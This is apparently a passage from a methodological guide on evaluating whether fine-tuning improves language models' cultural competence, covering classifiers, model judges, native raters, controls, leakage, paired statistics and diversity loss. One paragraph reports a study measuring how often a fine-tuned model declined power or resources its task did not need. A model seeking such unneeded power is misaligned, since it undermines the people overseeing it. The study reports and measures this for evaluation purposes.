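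The keyword part of the score is small, but it rose as Mistral moved further from the way Latin Americans answered. The two sets of human answers had keyword frequencies of 0.062 and 0.021, well below the original Mistral's 0.111, and fine-tuning raised Mistral's figure to 0.151. People seldom need to name their own culture when they talk about it. A keyword count also doesn't measure accuracy. The original Mistral put Uruguay on Paraguay's western border, and a count of country names would have scored this the same as the correct neighbour.

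The totals also have problems. Applying the formula to the published parts gives 0.18 and 0.39, which is about the same increase in points but a gain of 113%. The "before" figures for the 50 test questions are identical to those for the 54 tuning questions, and Mora-Reyes and colleagues describe human answers only for the 54. Readers therefore cannot tell what the team compared the new answers with.

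Word counts are still useful for describing what changed, since they are free and anyone can repeat them. If a tuned model names its target country twice as often, the evaluator should report that but not add it to a quality score.

### Safety classifiers

Beaver-Dam-7B, the classifier behind AlignCultura's safety score, was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset that labels harmful answers in 14 categories. Two categories come close to cultural insult, one for hate speech and offensive language and the other for discrimination, stereotypes and injustice. Most of the others concern dangers such as violence, drugs, self-harm and breaches of privacy. No category covers bad manners, condescension or getting a funeral custom wrong. The classifier can therefore flag an ethnic slur but miss polite advice that would embarrass anyone who followed it.

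*Pak3H* is an example of moving an English benchmark and its classifier to another language. It adapts Alpaca, BeaverTails and TruthfulQA to Urdu. Six Pakistani undergraduates served as annotators and rewrote items that depended on Western customs, for example by changing John to Ali or American driving rules to Pakistani ones. Of the 17,846 items, 2,341 needed rewriting and 15,177 needed only translation. The other 328 at first seemed irrelevant to Pakistan, but the team adapted them too.

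The helpfulness results show why the rewriting matters. The table gives the percentage-point drop in each model's win rate from the English original to the Urdu version.

| Model | Translated questions | Culturally rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 14.1 |

A test made only of translations would have shown Llama losing about 6 points. But the right-hand column is based on just 335 questions, and the margin of error on Llama's Urdu win rate alone is about 4.4 points. GPT-4o-mini's extra loss of 0.7 points could easily be chance, though Llama's extra loss of 8.2 points is less likely to be.

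*Pak3H* tested harmlessness by running the classifier on the ready-made answers that come with BeaverTails, in English and then in Urdu. The share classed as unsafe rose from 74.1% in English to 88.7% in Urdu. *Pak3H* attributes this rise to genuine model behaviour, but no model wrote new answers for the test. The result shows how the classifier responds to adapted text and can't show that any model is less safe in Urdu.

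Other figures from the same test also suggest that classifier errors contributed to the rise. Raw machine translations of the answers had an unsafe rate of 93.1%, so correcting the Urdu was enough to lower it by more than four points. Only 16% of the items were culturally adapted, and unless those items were unusually safe in English, they can explain only about 4 points of the 14.6-point rise. In a check of 300 Urdu items, the classifier agreed with human labels 88% of the time, compared with 92% in English. The 12% it got wrong in Urdu could account for most of the rise if nearly all were false alarms, but the team doesn't report how many were.

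To test a tuned model's safety, an evaluator has to generate answers from both the base and tuned models and classify them. If fine-tuning makes the model answer in Urdu where it used to answer in English, the measured unsafe rate may change only because the classifier's accuracy differs between the two languages. Comparing the classifier's labels with human labels on a few hundred answers in both languages would show the size of this effect.

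### Model judges

A model judge can assess meaning, so it is more flexible than a classifier with fixed categories. Developers use similar models, called reward models, to score answers during training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests how well reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers. It has 8,576 questions about everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use, and covers ten cultures, each with its own language.

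Each question comes with four answers. A strong model wrote the good one using the right cultural reference material, and other models wrote the three bad ones using mismatched material. A scorer that guesses picks the good answer 25% of the time. In 2025, the best scorer tested, Qwen3-235B, picked it 76.5% of the time. The scorers did best on safety and worst on values. Newer models may well do better.

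Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tested what the scorers responded to by changing the answers in 300 Arabic, Chinese and Spanish examples in four ways. One change altered the central cultural fact but kept the culture's name, so a good scorer should react strongly to it. The other three removed the culture's name, switched the language or rephrased the sentences, and the researchers expected a good scorer to react little to them.

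The three scorers with the highest benchmark scores, out of ten, reacted more to the altered fact than to the surface changes. The other seven did the reverse. The claim in the paper's abstract that scoring relies mainly on surface features is therefore true only of the seven weaker scorers. The language change is also a questionable test, because a scorer can reasonably mark down an answer in a language the user didn't choose.

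This weakness is serious for cultural fine-tuning because training often teaches a model to name the culture and use its vocabulary, and a weak judge may reward both. Evaluators can run the same test on their own judge by deleting the culture's name from 50 good answers and replacing the key custom with a wrong one in another 50. If the deletions lower the scores more than the errors do, they need another judge.

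The judge should come from a different model family than the tested model, as in CultureLLM's evaluation. It also shouldn't be the model that supplied the training signal. CultureRL's rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, so a high score from that judge would mainly show that the trained model had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

#### Giving the judge a rubric

A judge needs more guidance than "rate the cultural quality of this answer". *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful example of a grading scheme. In its system, one model writes out the norms that apply to a situation and a second model writes the reply. A judge compares each norm with a reference and gives four scores from 0 to 4. The right-hand column below applies the scheme, with invented examples, to NormAd's Egyptian custom of leaving a little food on the plate.

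| Score | What the judge checks | A norm that would lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Normative fidelity | Does it keep the same expectation, for the same people and conditions? | "Guests should finish everything." |
| Relevance | Does it apply to this situation? | "Greet older relatives first." |
| Completeness | Does it keep the qualifications without adding claims or overgeneralising? | "Egyptians never finish a meal." |
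| Overall alignment | How good is it as a whole? | Any of the above |

The judge gives the overall score separately instead of averaging the other three, and the headline figure, NormScore, is the overall score divided by 4. The judge is told to ignore style, fluency, length and shared wording. This scheme grades norms, so anyone using it on finished answers would have to add a check on the quality of the advice. A correct custom also gets no credit if the reference leaves it out.

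Zhang, Li and colleagues score finished answers with two other measures. The judge lists the claims about norms in an answer and marks which ones match the reference. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one match, and Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims that match. An answer that lists five customs and gets one right counts fully towards Coverage but scores only 0.2 on Faithfulness. If Coverage were the only measure, a model could score higher by naming more customs.

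Two annotators checked the judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, on 200 answers without knowing which system had written them. For Coverage, their Cohen's kappa with the judge was 0.67 and 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa with each other was 0.68, so by this measure the judge was as good as another person.

The judge still overestimated the effect of fine-tuning, because its errors mostly favoured the tuned model. It put Coverage at 52% for the untuned Qwen3.5-4B and 64% for the fine-tuned version, a gain of 12 points. The annotators' figures were 51% and 55%, a gain of 4 points. With 50 answers per system, chance may explain some of the difference between the two gains, but a single agreement figure would not have shown it.

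Judge scores also vary between runs. When the same judge scored 483 answers twice, it gave the same Coverage verdict 93.2% of the time but the same Faithfulness score only about 60% of the time. The average scores changed by at most 1.8 points. Such a judge can be used to compare averages over hundreds of answers, but its score for any one answer is unreliable.

### Native raters

CARE, the preference dataset described earlier, shows that native speakers can help find material for questions as well as score answers. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about cultural entities, opinions, social norms, everyday knowledge, and language and proverbs. For social norms and everyday knowledge, they had native speakers who had experience abroad search for posts about culture shock, which tend to mention things that locals don't bother to write down. Native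 speakers then ranked answers from nine models and rated them out of 10. To check consistency, other native speakers rated the answers to 75 questions each. Agreement was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

Preference training on these ratings raised every model's average score in every language, though some of the gains are tiny.

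| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Native speakers provided the training ratings, but GPT-4o produced the scores in this table by comparing each answer with a human-written one. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's ratings and those of native annotators. That is high, but correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every answer exactly two points higher than the annotators did would still have a correlation of 1. A judge can also tell a terrible answer from an excellent one more easily than it can detect Qwen's 0.33-point gain in Chinese. Llama's gain of 1.10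 points is much less likely to result from scoring error.

Native speakers know some parts of their culture better than others. Guo and colleagues asked annotators which questions they could answer without looking anything up. They said they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms, but the Arabic speakers could answer only 20% of those about language and proverbs, and the Japanese speakers only 17% of those about cultural entities. Raters can judge whether a reply to a grandmother sounds rude, but they need a reference to check an answer about a historical figure.

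#### Finding suitable raters

Nationality alone is a weak test of whether someone can speak for a culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. They accepted candidates whose nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity together showed a lasting connection to the culture. Candidates also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

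The team then selected raters for variety in age, sex, and region or ethnic group, recruiting more people from underrepresented groups as it went. It tracked five regions in China and ethnicity in Singapore. It hired local firms to find people because the usual online platform had only dozens of candidates in China and Singapore. CARE's raters were a narrower group, mostly international students.

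Variety among scorers matters because demographic groups within one culture can differ almost as much as cultures do. On a standard values questionnaire, Yao and colleagues found an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Five students from one university could agree on every score and still misrepresent their parents' generation.

Raters should score cultural accuracy, respect and usefulness separately, because asking them "Which answer is better?" is a poor way to measure cultural fit. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

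### When raters from one culture disagree

Suppose ten raters from one country score a reply about living with a partner before marriage, and five give it 9 while five give it 2. The average, 5.5, doesn't reflect any rater's opinion, so the evaluator has to find out why they disagree before using it.

Some disagreements between raters come from mistakes. A reliable source can settle a disagreement over the date of a holiday, and if raters read the instructions differently, the evaluator can clarify them and have everyone score the answer again. Other disagreements arise because raters are answering different questions. One may report a personal view and another what the neighbours would think. When Yao and colleagues asked participants for both views separately, the two were similar but not identical. The community's expectations are the more relevant standard for a claim about etiquette,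 while people's own views are more relevant for a claim about matching their values.

If the raters understand the question and still disagree, their community is probably divided. The evaluator should then keep all the ratings and check whether they split by age, region, religion or some other trait. A good answer describes the division, so raters from both sides can judge whether it treats their view fairly. Discarding disputed questions, as CulturalBench does, would remove the cases where a model giving advice is most likely to stereotype.

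Differences in raters' strictness are easier to handle. If every rater scores both the base and the tuned model's answers, the evaluator can calculate the change in each rater's scores and average the changes. A harsh rater lowers both models' scores, so the harshness cancels out.

### Validating a judge on a human-rated sample

Few projects can afford human ratings for every answer. A workable compromise is to have people rate a sample of the answers, measure the judge's errors on that sample, and use the judge for the rest.

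1. Draw questions at random from every culture and topic in the test, and collect the base and tuned models' answers to each.
2. Hide which model wrote each answer, and have at least two native raters score it before they see the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how well the raters agree with each other. If they hardly agree, the instructions or the question need work, and no judge can fix that.
4. Settle the judge's prompt on one part of the sample, then measure its agreement with the raters on another part.
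5. Compare the judge with the raters **separately for the base and tuned models**.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each model, which both the raters and the judge mark as pass or fail.

| | Base model | Tuned model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and judge both pass it | 52 | 62 | 114 |
| Only the raters pass it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Only the judge passes it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Both fail it | 32 | 22 | 54 |

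The judge agrees with the raters on 114 + 54 = 168 of 200 answers, or 84%. Some of that agreement is luck. The raters pass 62% of the answers and the judge passes 68%, so two scorers passing answers at random at those rates would agree 0.62 × 0.68 + 0.38 × 0.32 = 54.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge fills:

κ = (0.84 − 0.543) / (1 − 0.543) = 0.65.

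Raw agreement can be high while kappa is low when most items fall into one category. *Pak3H*'s annotators sorted the helpfulness questions by how much cultural adaptation they needed. They agreed 90.7% of the time, but their multi-rater kappa was only 0.453 because 92% of the questions needed only translation. Reporting both figures helps readers avoid overestimating or underestimating the agreement.

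The judge overstates the gain from fine-tuning. The raters pass 60 of the base model's answers and 64 of the tuned model's, a gain of 4 points, whereas the judge passes 60 and 76, a gain of 16. This happens even though the judge's kappa of 0.65 would satisfy many researchers and it agrees with the raters equally often on both models. The judge wrongly passes as many of the base model's answers as it wrongly fails, but nearly all its errors on the tuned model are wrong passes.

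The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the judge's bias in favor of the tuned model, which is 12 points here. If the judge finds a 15-point gain on the full test of 1,000 questions, the corrected gain is 3 points. However, with only 100 rated answers per model, the correction has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the evaluator can detect a badly biased judge but can't confirm a small gain. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,300 rated answers per model. This would cost about $4,700 per culture at the $18 an hour that Guo and colleagues paid, with two raters per answer and three minutes per rating.

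## Comparing the model before and after training

A higher score after training doesn't show that the cultural content of the training data caused the gain, even if the scorer is reliable. The model may only have learned to follow the answer format, or the gain may be due to chance. Evaluators can test such explanations by adding comparisons.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
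| Base model with the same prompts, sampling settings and scorer | The test changed, not the model |
| Base model with a prompt that names the culture | A prompt would have done as well |
| Base model fine-tuned on the same amount of unrelated data | Any further training would have raised the score |
| Base model fine-tuned on another culture's data | The model learned the type of question, not the culture |
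| Questions kept out of the training data | The model memorised the answers |
| Paired statistics | The gain is chance |

### Controls for the prompt and the training

Test settings can affect the comparison, and keeping them the same is hard. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured how often the model declined power or resources that its task didn't need. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the rate was 1.2 points below a control model's with reasoning on and 30.4 points below with reasoning off. Cultural answers may not depend on reasoning this much, but evaluators should use the same setting for both models and preferably test with reasoning on and off. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Evaluators can estimate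 the noise in their results by asking the base model every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers as if they came from different models.

For the prompt-only control, the evaluator should change only the words that name the culture. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used this design with several GPT models, keeping the questions and model settings the same. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, naming the country brought later GPT models closer to local values in 71% to 81% of countries, so fine-tuning has to do better than prompting alone. The evaluator should test the base and tuned models both with and without the prompt, because the tuned model's advantage may disappear when both models get the prompt, as Gervásio's did on the Portuguese test.

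Adding any personal details to a prompt can change the answers. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) therefore includes placebo prompts that give the model a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. If a zodiac sign changes the score as much as a nationality does, the effect isn't cultural. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses a prompt with no profile as its baseline. Sampling settings also need to match. Yao and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for their neutral and cultural prompts but 0.2 for prompts that described an individual, so only the neutral and cultural prompts can be compared on wording alone.

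The next control is a model fine-tuned on something else, such as Liu and colleagues' mathematics-trained model, described earlier. A closer match would be trained on the same questions with different answers. Kaplan trained the control on correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions as the other models, so that it differed from them only in the content of the advice. The cultural equivalent would be to train one model on Egyptian answers and another on, say, Brazilian answers to the same questions.

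In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on three-option multiple-choice questions about daily life in 13 Arab countries. They gave the model 12 examples from one place, either in the prompt or as training data.

| Source of the 12 examples | Accuracy, examples in the prompt | Accuracy, examples used for training |
|---|---|---|
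| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 67.2% |

Without the American and Indonesian rows, a developer could have reported a gain of more than 17 points in knowledge of Arab culture. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense transfers between distant cultures. A simpler explanation is that the examples taught Qwen how to answer this type of question. When the researchers instead gave the model no options to choose from and measured which ending it assigned the highest probability, Arab examples in the prompt raised accuracy only from 32.9% to 35.8%, and American examples raised it to 35.0%.

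Learning the format can also reduce the number of unusable answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, after training on survey data, a Llama 3.1 8B model with no conversational training improved its average score on detecting offensive language from 23.8 to 27.2, and its share of invalid answers fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. The study also trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on every culture. With the conversational version of Llama, a culture's own adapter scored on average only 76% as high as the best adapter for that culture. If survey training had taught each adapter its own culture, that figure should have been close to 100%.

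### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contain a test question or give away its answer. Developers usually check for it by searching the training data for the wording of the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, reports a search for runs of eight matching word fragments and acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. CulturaX's duplicate filter also compares wording, so it has a similar weakness.

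A training example can reveal the answer to a test question even when the two share almost no words. For example, a model might be trained on "In Cairo, an empty plate tells your host that you are still hungry" and then asked whether Michael behaved well when he finished everything at a friend's dinner in Egypt. Cultural fine-tuning is especially prone to this problem because methods such as CultureLLM generate many versions of each survey question. If the evaluator divides those versions at random, some versions of a question will go into training and others into the test. The evaluator should split the original questions or norms between training and test before rewording them.

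In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for programming problems that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. No published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches. They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy on the other half, which it had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR questions left accuracy between 65% and 69%.

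A question can therefore be too easy a test even if it is absent from the training data, because the model can learn the benchmark's style from rewritten versions of other questions in it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark. On the one they paired with MuSR, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%, though this is weak evidence because the model started barely above chance. Training on rewritten problems from one programming test did improve results on another, from 55% to 67%. The researchers did not test cultural questions.

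A model judge can find some leaks that word matching misses. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), developers shortlisted likely matches and had a judge look for copies, paraphrases and leaked answers. In two trials with planted leaks, it caught 87.5% and 79.1%. The developers removed only about 0.09% of their training samples, but those samples matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

Test answers can also leak through a persona prompt. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. The personas included phrases such as "strongly traditional", based on the survey's indices. Those indices were calculated partly from answers to two of the six test questions, so the prompt contained a hint about what the model had to predict. Leaving out the two questions didn't change how the models compared,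 but a stricter test would use personas built without those answers.

### Paired statistics

The base and tuned models answer the same questions, so the evaluator should calculate the change on each question and then average the changes. This cancels out differences in difficulty between questions, as it does with raters' strictness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method wherever it is practicable. If dᵢ is the tuned model's score minus the base model's on question i, d̄ is the average of these differences and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

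SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))],

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

In an invented example, the base model gets 240 of 400 questions right and the tuned model gets 256, a gain of 4 percentage points. The tuned model corrects 32 of the base model's errors but makes 16 new ones. The paired standard error is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 and excludes zero. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from −2.7 to 10.7.

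Ziaei's results show the same effect. Survey training raised Tulu 3 70B's accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%. The intervals for the two scores overlap (43.1 to 56.8 and 52.0 to 63.8), but the paired interval for the gain is only 7.5 to 8.8 points. That narrow interval is a little misleading because the 71 combinations of country and question that Ziaei resampled came from only six questions. The gain on six different questions could easily fall outside it.

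Several versions of one question also count as one piece of evidence. Kaplan used six versions of each question on self-interest and calculated intervals by bootstrapping, drawing whole questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the change 10,000 times. Under the same study's rule for planning tests, the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. In the invented example this is 4.8 points, so the test would often miss a true gain of 4 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

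When there is a control model, the evaluator has to compare it directly with the tuned model. Even if the tuned model improved significantly and the control did not, the difference between them may be due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more models. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed would show how much the result varies between training runs.

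### The Bielik and Qwen experiment

Czolgowski and Iyasele used several of these safeguards. They asked each model how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10 and collected 100 answers for each of 63 Chinese, Slovak and American personas. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and the human answers.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba in China. For each, they picked the five personas that the model served worst, using the lower end of each persona's confidence interval so that a small, noisy group wouldn't qualify by chance. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. The training data paired each persona with its group's most common answer to each of a set of other survey questions, about 236 questions per American persona and 201 per Chinese persona. None of these questions concerned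 religion.

The persona prompt, temperature and number of answers were the same before and after training, so changes in the prompt or settings can't explain the results. Negative figures in the table mean the model moved closer to the human answers.

| Change in distance after training | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Five target personas | −16.8% (all 5 improved) | +13.9% (4 of 5 worsened) |
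| Other Chinese personas | +50.2% (20 of 23 worsened) | +27.6% (16 of 18 worsened) |
| Slovak personas | −10.4% (20 of 23 improved) | +1.6% (9 improved, 10 worsened) |
| Other American personas | +6.3% (6 improved, 6 worsened) | −13.5% (15 of 17 improved) |

Bielik's gain on its five targets was statistically significant. Qwen's loss was not significant after Czolgowski and Iyasele corrected for running four tests.

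#### How the average hid the damage

The average distance for Bielik's 58 other personas rose by 0.019, which was not significant. The increase was small because the Slovak gains offset some of the Chinese losses, so the average alone does not show that the training harmed some groups. The average Chinese distance rose from 0.173 to about 0.250, while the Slovak one fell from 0.249 to about 0.217.

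The non-significant result also doesn't rule out a meaningful average effect. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.002 to 0.040 for that effect, and the upper end is more than two-thirds of the average improvement for the five targets (0.058). Across all 63 personas, the average distance from the human answers rose slightly after tuning, from about 0.232 to 0.245. Across all 17 American personas, it fell by only about 4%.

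The five personas that Bielik served worst changed completely after training. Before, all five were American, with distances of up to 0.365. Afterwards, all five were Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over, with distances of up to 0.439. The highest distance was for Chinese men aged 65 or over with little education. It had risen by 251%, which implies a starting distance of about 0.125, well below the Chinese average, so Bielik had served this group relatively well before training.

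#### Cultural learning or a general shift?

Bielik's adapter improved on a question about religion after training only on other topics, which rules out simple memorisation of the answer. From this, Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude in their results that the adapter learned "transferable cultural patterns". But a model can also get closer to a group's answers by giving higher numbers to everyone, and in their discussion they describe the effect as a global shift.

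The distance measure makes this easy to see. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, k. Raising it by one point changes the distance by

(share of people who answered k or lower − share who answered higher than k) / 9.

If 65% of a group answered higher than 5, moving the model's answer from 5 to 6 reduces its distance from the group by 0.033. Before training, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time when playing an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, while 37% of real men in that group chose 10. Higher answers would bring Bielik closer to the group regardless of what it knew about American culture. For Chinese personas, Bielik mostly answered 1 or 2. Since 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, any rise in its answers would increase the distance.

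A general shift also explains why the Slovak personas improved. The training data contained no Slovak answers, but Slovaks' average answer is 6.4, close to the Americans' 6.7. The 12 American personas outside the training set are the strongest evidence against cultural learning. If the adapter had learned how Americans tend to think, most of them should have improved, but only half did. A general shift doesn't fully explain their results either. Before training, their average distance was already lower than the targets', so the shift may have gone too far for some of them.

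Qwen doesn't fit the idea of transferable patterns. Its training data came from largely secular Chinese groups, yet the published curves for one target persona show its answers about God moving even higher. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the training pushed the answers down and that Qwen's earlier safety training resisted this for Chinese personas. That could explain why the answers didn't fall, but not why they rose. Qwen may instead have learned to favour certain numbers because they were common answers in the training data.

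Czolgowski and Iyasele also report that Bielik's side effects grew with a persona's cultural distance from the training targets, with a correlation of 0.57. But they measured this distance from national averages, so the 58 personas have only three distance values, two of them nearly the same. The correlation mostly shows again that the Chinese personas did worse than the Slovak and American ones.

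Three further tests could help separate cultural learning from a shift in the numbers:

- **Reverse the scale**, so that 1 means God is very important. A model that has learned American views should now give lower numbers, while one that has learned to prefer high numbers will not.
- **Train on another country's answers** to the same questions. If Slovak or Chinese answers help the American personas just as much, the American content wasn't responsible.
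- **Shuffle the training answers** between questions with the same scale. This keeps how often each number appears but removes its connection to the question.

#### How far the result goes

The experiment covers one survey question and three countries, so it can't show whether the same pattern would appear for politics or family life. Each model had only five target personas. Bielik's p-value of 0.002 shows that those five improved consistently, but it is little evidence that the improvement would hold for other questions, prompts or training runs, since the study used one prompt template and reports one run per model.

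Choosing the worst-served groups can also exaggerate a gain, because some of them look bad partly by chance and will look better when tested again. Similarly, Kaplan chose a test because it had shown a large change in a preliminary run, and the change fell from 18 points to 12 with new questions. This effect probably accounts for little of Bielik's gain, since the human answers were the same before and after training and each persona had 100 model answers. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using one batch of answers to choose the groups and another to measure their starting point.

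The training data contained only each group's most common answer, which left out any disagreement within a group. The experiment also can't show why Bielik improved on its targets and Qwen did not. Qwen is smaller, but it also started further from its targets, had slightly less training data and had different target personas.

### What to report

A developer who claims that fine-tuning improved a model's cultural competence should report the following alongside the main result.

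- **Results by group.** Give scores before and after training for every culture in the test, including those absent from the training data, and the number of subgroups that improved or worsened. Where a starting score is low, add the change in points, since a percentage can make it look much larger.
- **Worst-served groups.** List the worst five or ten before and after training, with their scores. An improvement for the original list isn't enough if other groups have taken their place.
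- **General ability.** Run a general knowledge test on both models. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, the conversational Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.4 on one before training. Afterwards eight of its ten cultural adapters scored lower, with results from 40.1 to 46.1. Training only on NormAd's etiquette material cut the average to 19.6, probably in part because the model became worse at following instructions.
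- **Safety.** Check whether the tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, since harmless training data can weaken refusals. Kaplan's Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before training and 79% after training on correct medical advice. With only 35 requests, that drop could be chance. By Kaplan's figures, reliably detecting a 5-point change would take about 300.
- **Confidence intervals.** Give a paired interval for every change, including side effects. Where the claim is that nothing changed, state how large a change the data still allow.
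- **Test conditions.** Publish the prompts, sampling and reasoning settings, rates of refused and invalid answers, results for each control, and the number of training runs.

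## Checking whether the model has only learned the majority answer

Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, and a model has no other information about the people in it. If the model always answers yes, it matches 60% of people. If it answers yes at random 60% of the time, it matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, even though its answers reproduce the group's split.

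The same holds for any number of options. If pₖ is the share of people who choose option k, a model that always gives the most common answer scores the largest pₖ. A model that gives each answer as often as people do scores Σpₖ², which is never higher. Partial credit has a similar weakness, but the best fixed answer is then the median. A developer who picks the most accurate model may therefore pick one that gives everyone in a group the same answer.

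Ziaei found this trade-off with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When the model stated a percentage for each option and a program drew answers from those percentages, the answers came closer to the human distributions, but accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%.

### Higher alignment, less diversity

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, looked for this problem in six small open models, using answers from 14 countries to 31 World Values Survey questions. They fine-tuned each model on the answers of 20 people per country and tested it on the answers of 80 others to the same questions. Both scores use partial credit, S, and run from 0 to 100.

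- **Alignment** is the average of S between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer.
- **Diversity** is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for two personas from different countries.

Fine-tuning raised every model's alignment, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell below 11 in every case, compared with 37.9 for real people. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

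| Model | Diversity | Gave the commonest answer | Options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
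| Real people | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The last column shows that after training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave almost every persona the same answer to nearly every question, regardless of the persona's country, age or class.

That answer was often not the most common one, though. A model that had only learned the majority answer would score 100% in the third column, and none of these models reached 58%. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "not very much" is a cautious choice close to most human opinions, but "somewhat" would have earned more partial credit, because an answer that more than half of people give is always the median. The training data may be a better explanation. The team deliberately chose varied training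 answers, so the most common answer in training may not have been the most common in the population.

The loss of diversity doesn't seem to come from Western training data. The team trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian answers, and its diversity was just as low.

#### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is low-rank bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn solutions that use few independent directions in their internal space. They suggest that fine-tuning can therefore use only a narrow part of that space, so the strongest cultural signals crowd out the weaker ones.

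As evidence, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and pooled the lists. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons on the original model's list were also on the tuned model's list. For most models, there were also less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons on the original list, so the tuned model relied on a smaller set.

This fits the hypothesis but is far from confirming it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the model with one tuned on something unrelated to culture, so the neurons may have changed because the model had learned to reply with only an option number. They describe the analysis as a way of interpreting the result and do not claim to have shown a cause.

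### How much of the human spread is left

Ziaei measured variety within each country instead of between countries. The test used the six held-out questions described earlier, and the models answered as people from 12 countries. The spread ratio is

σᵣ = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the human answers,

calculated for each question in each country and then averaged. A ratio of 1 matches the human spread, and 0 means that everyone in a country got the same answer. The Wasserstein distances in the table are in scale points, so they aren't comparable with the 0-to-1 distances in earlier sections.

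| Model or rule | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
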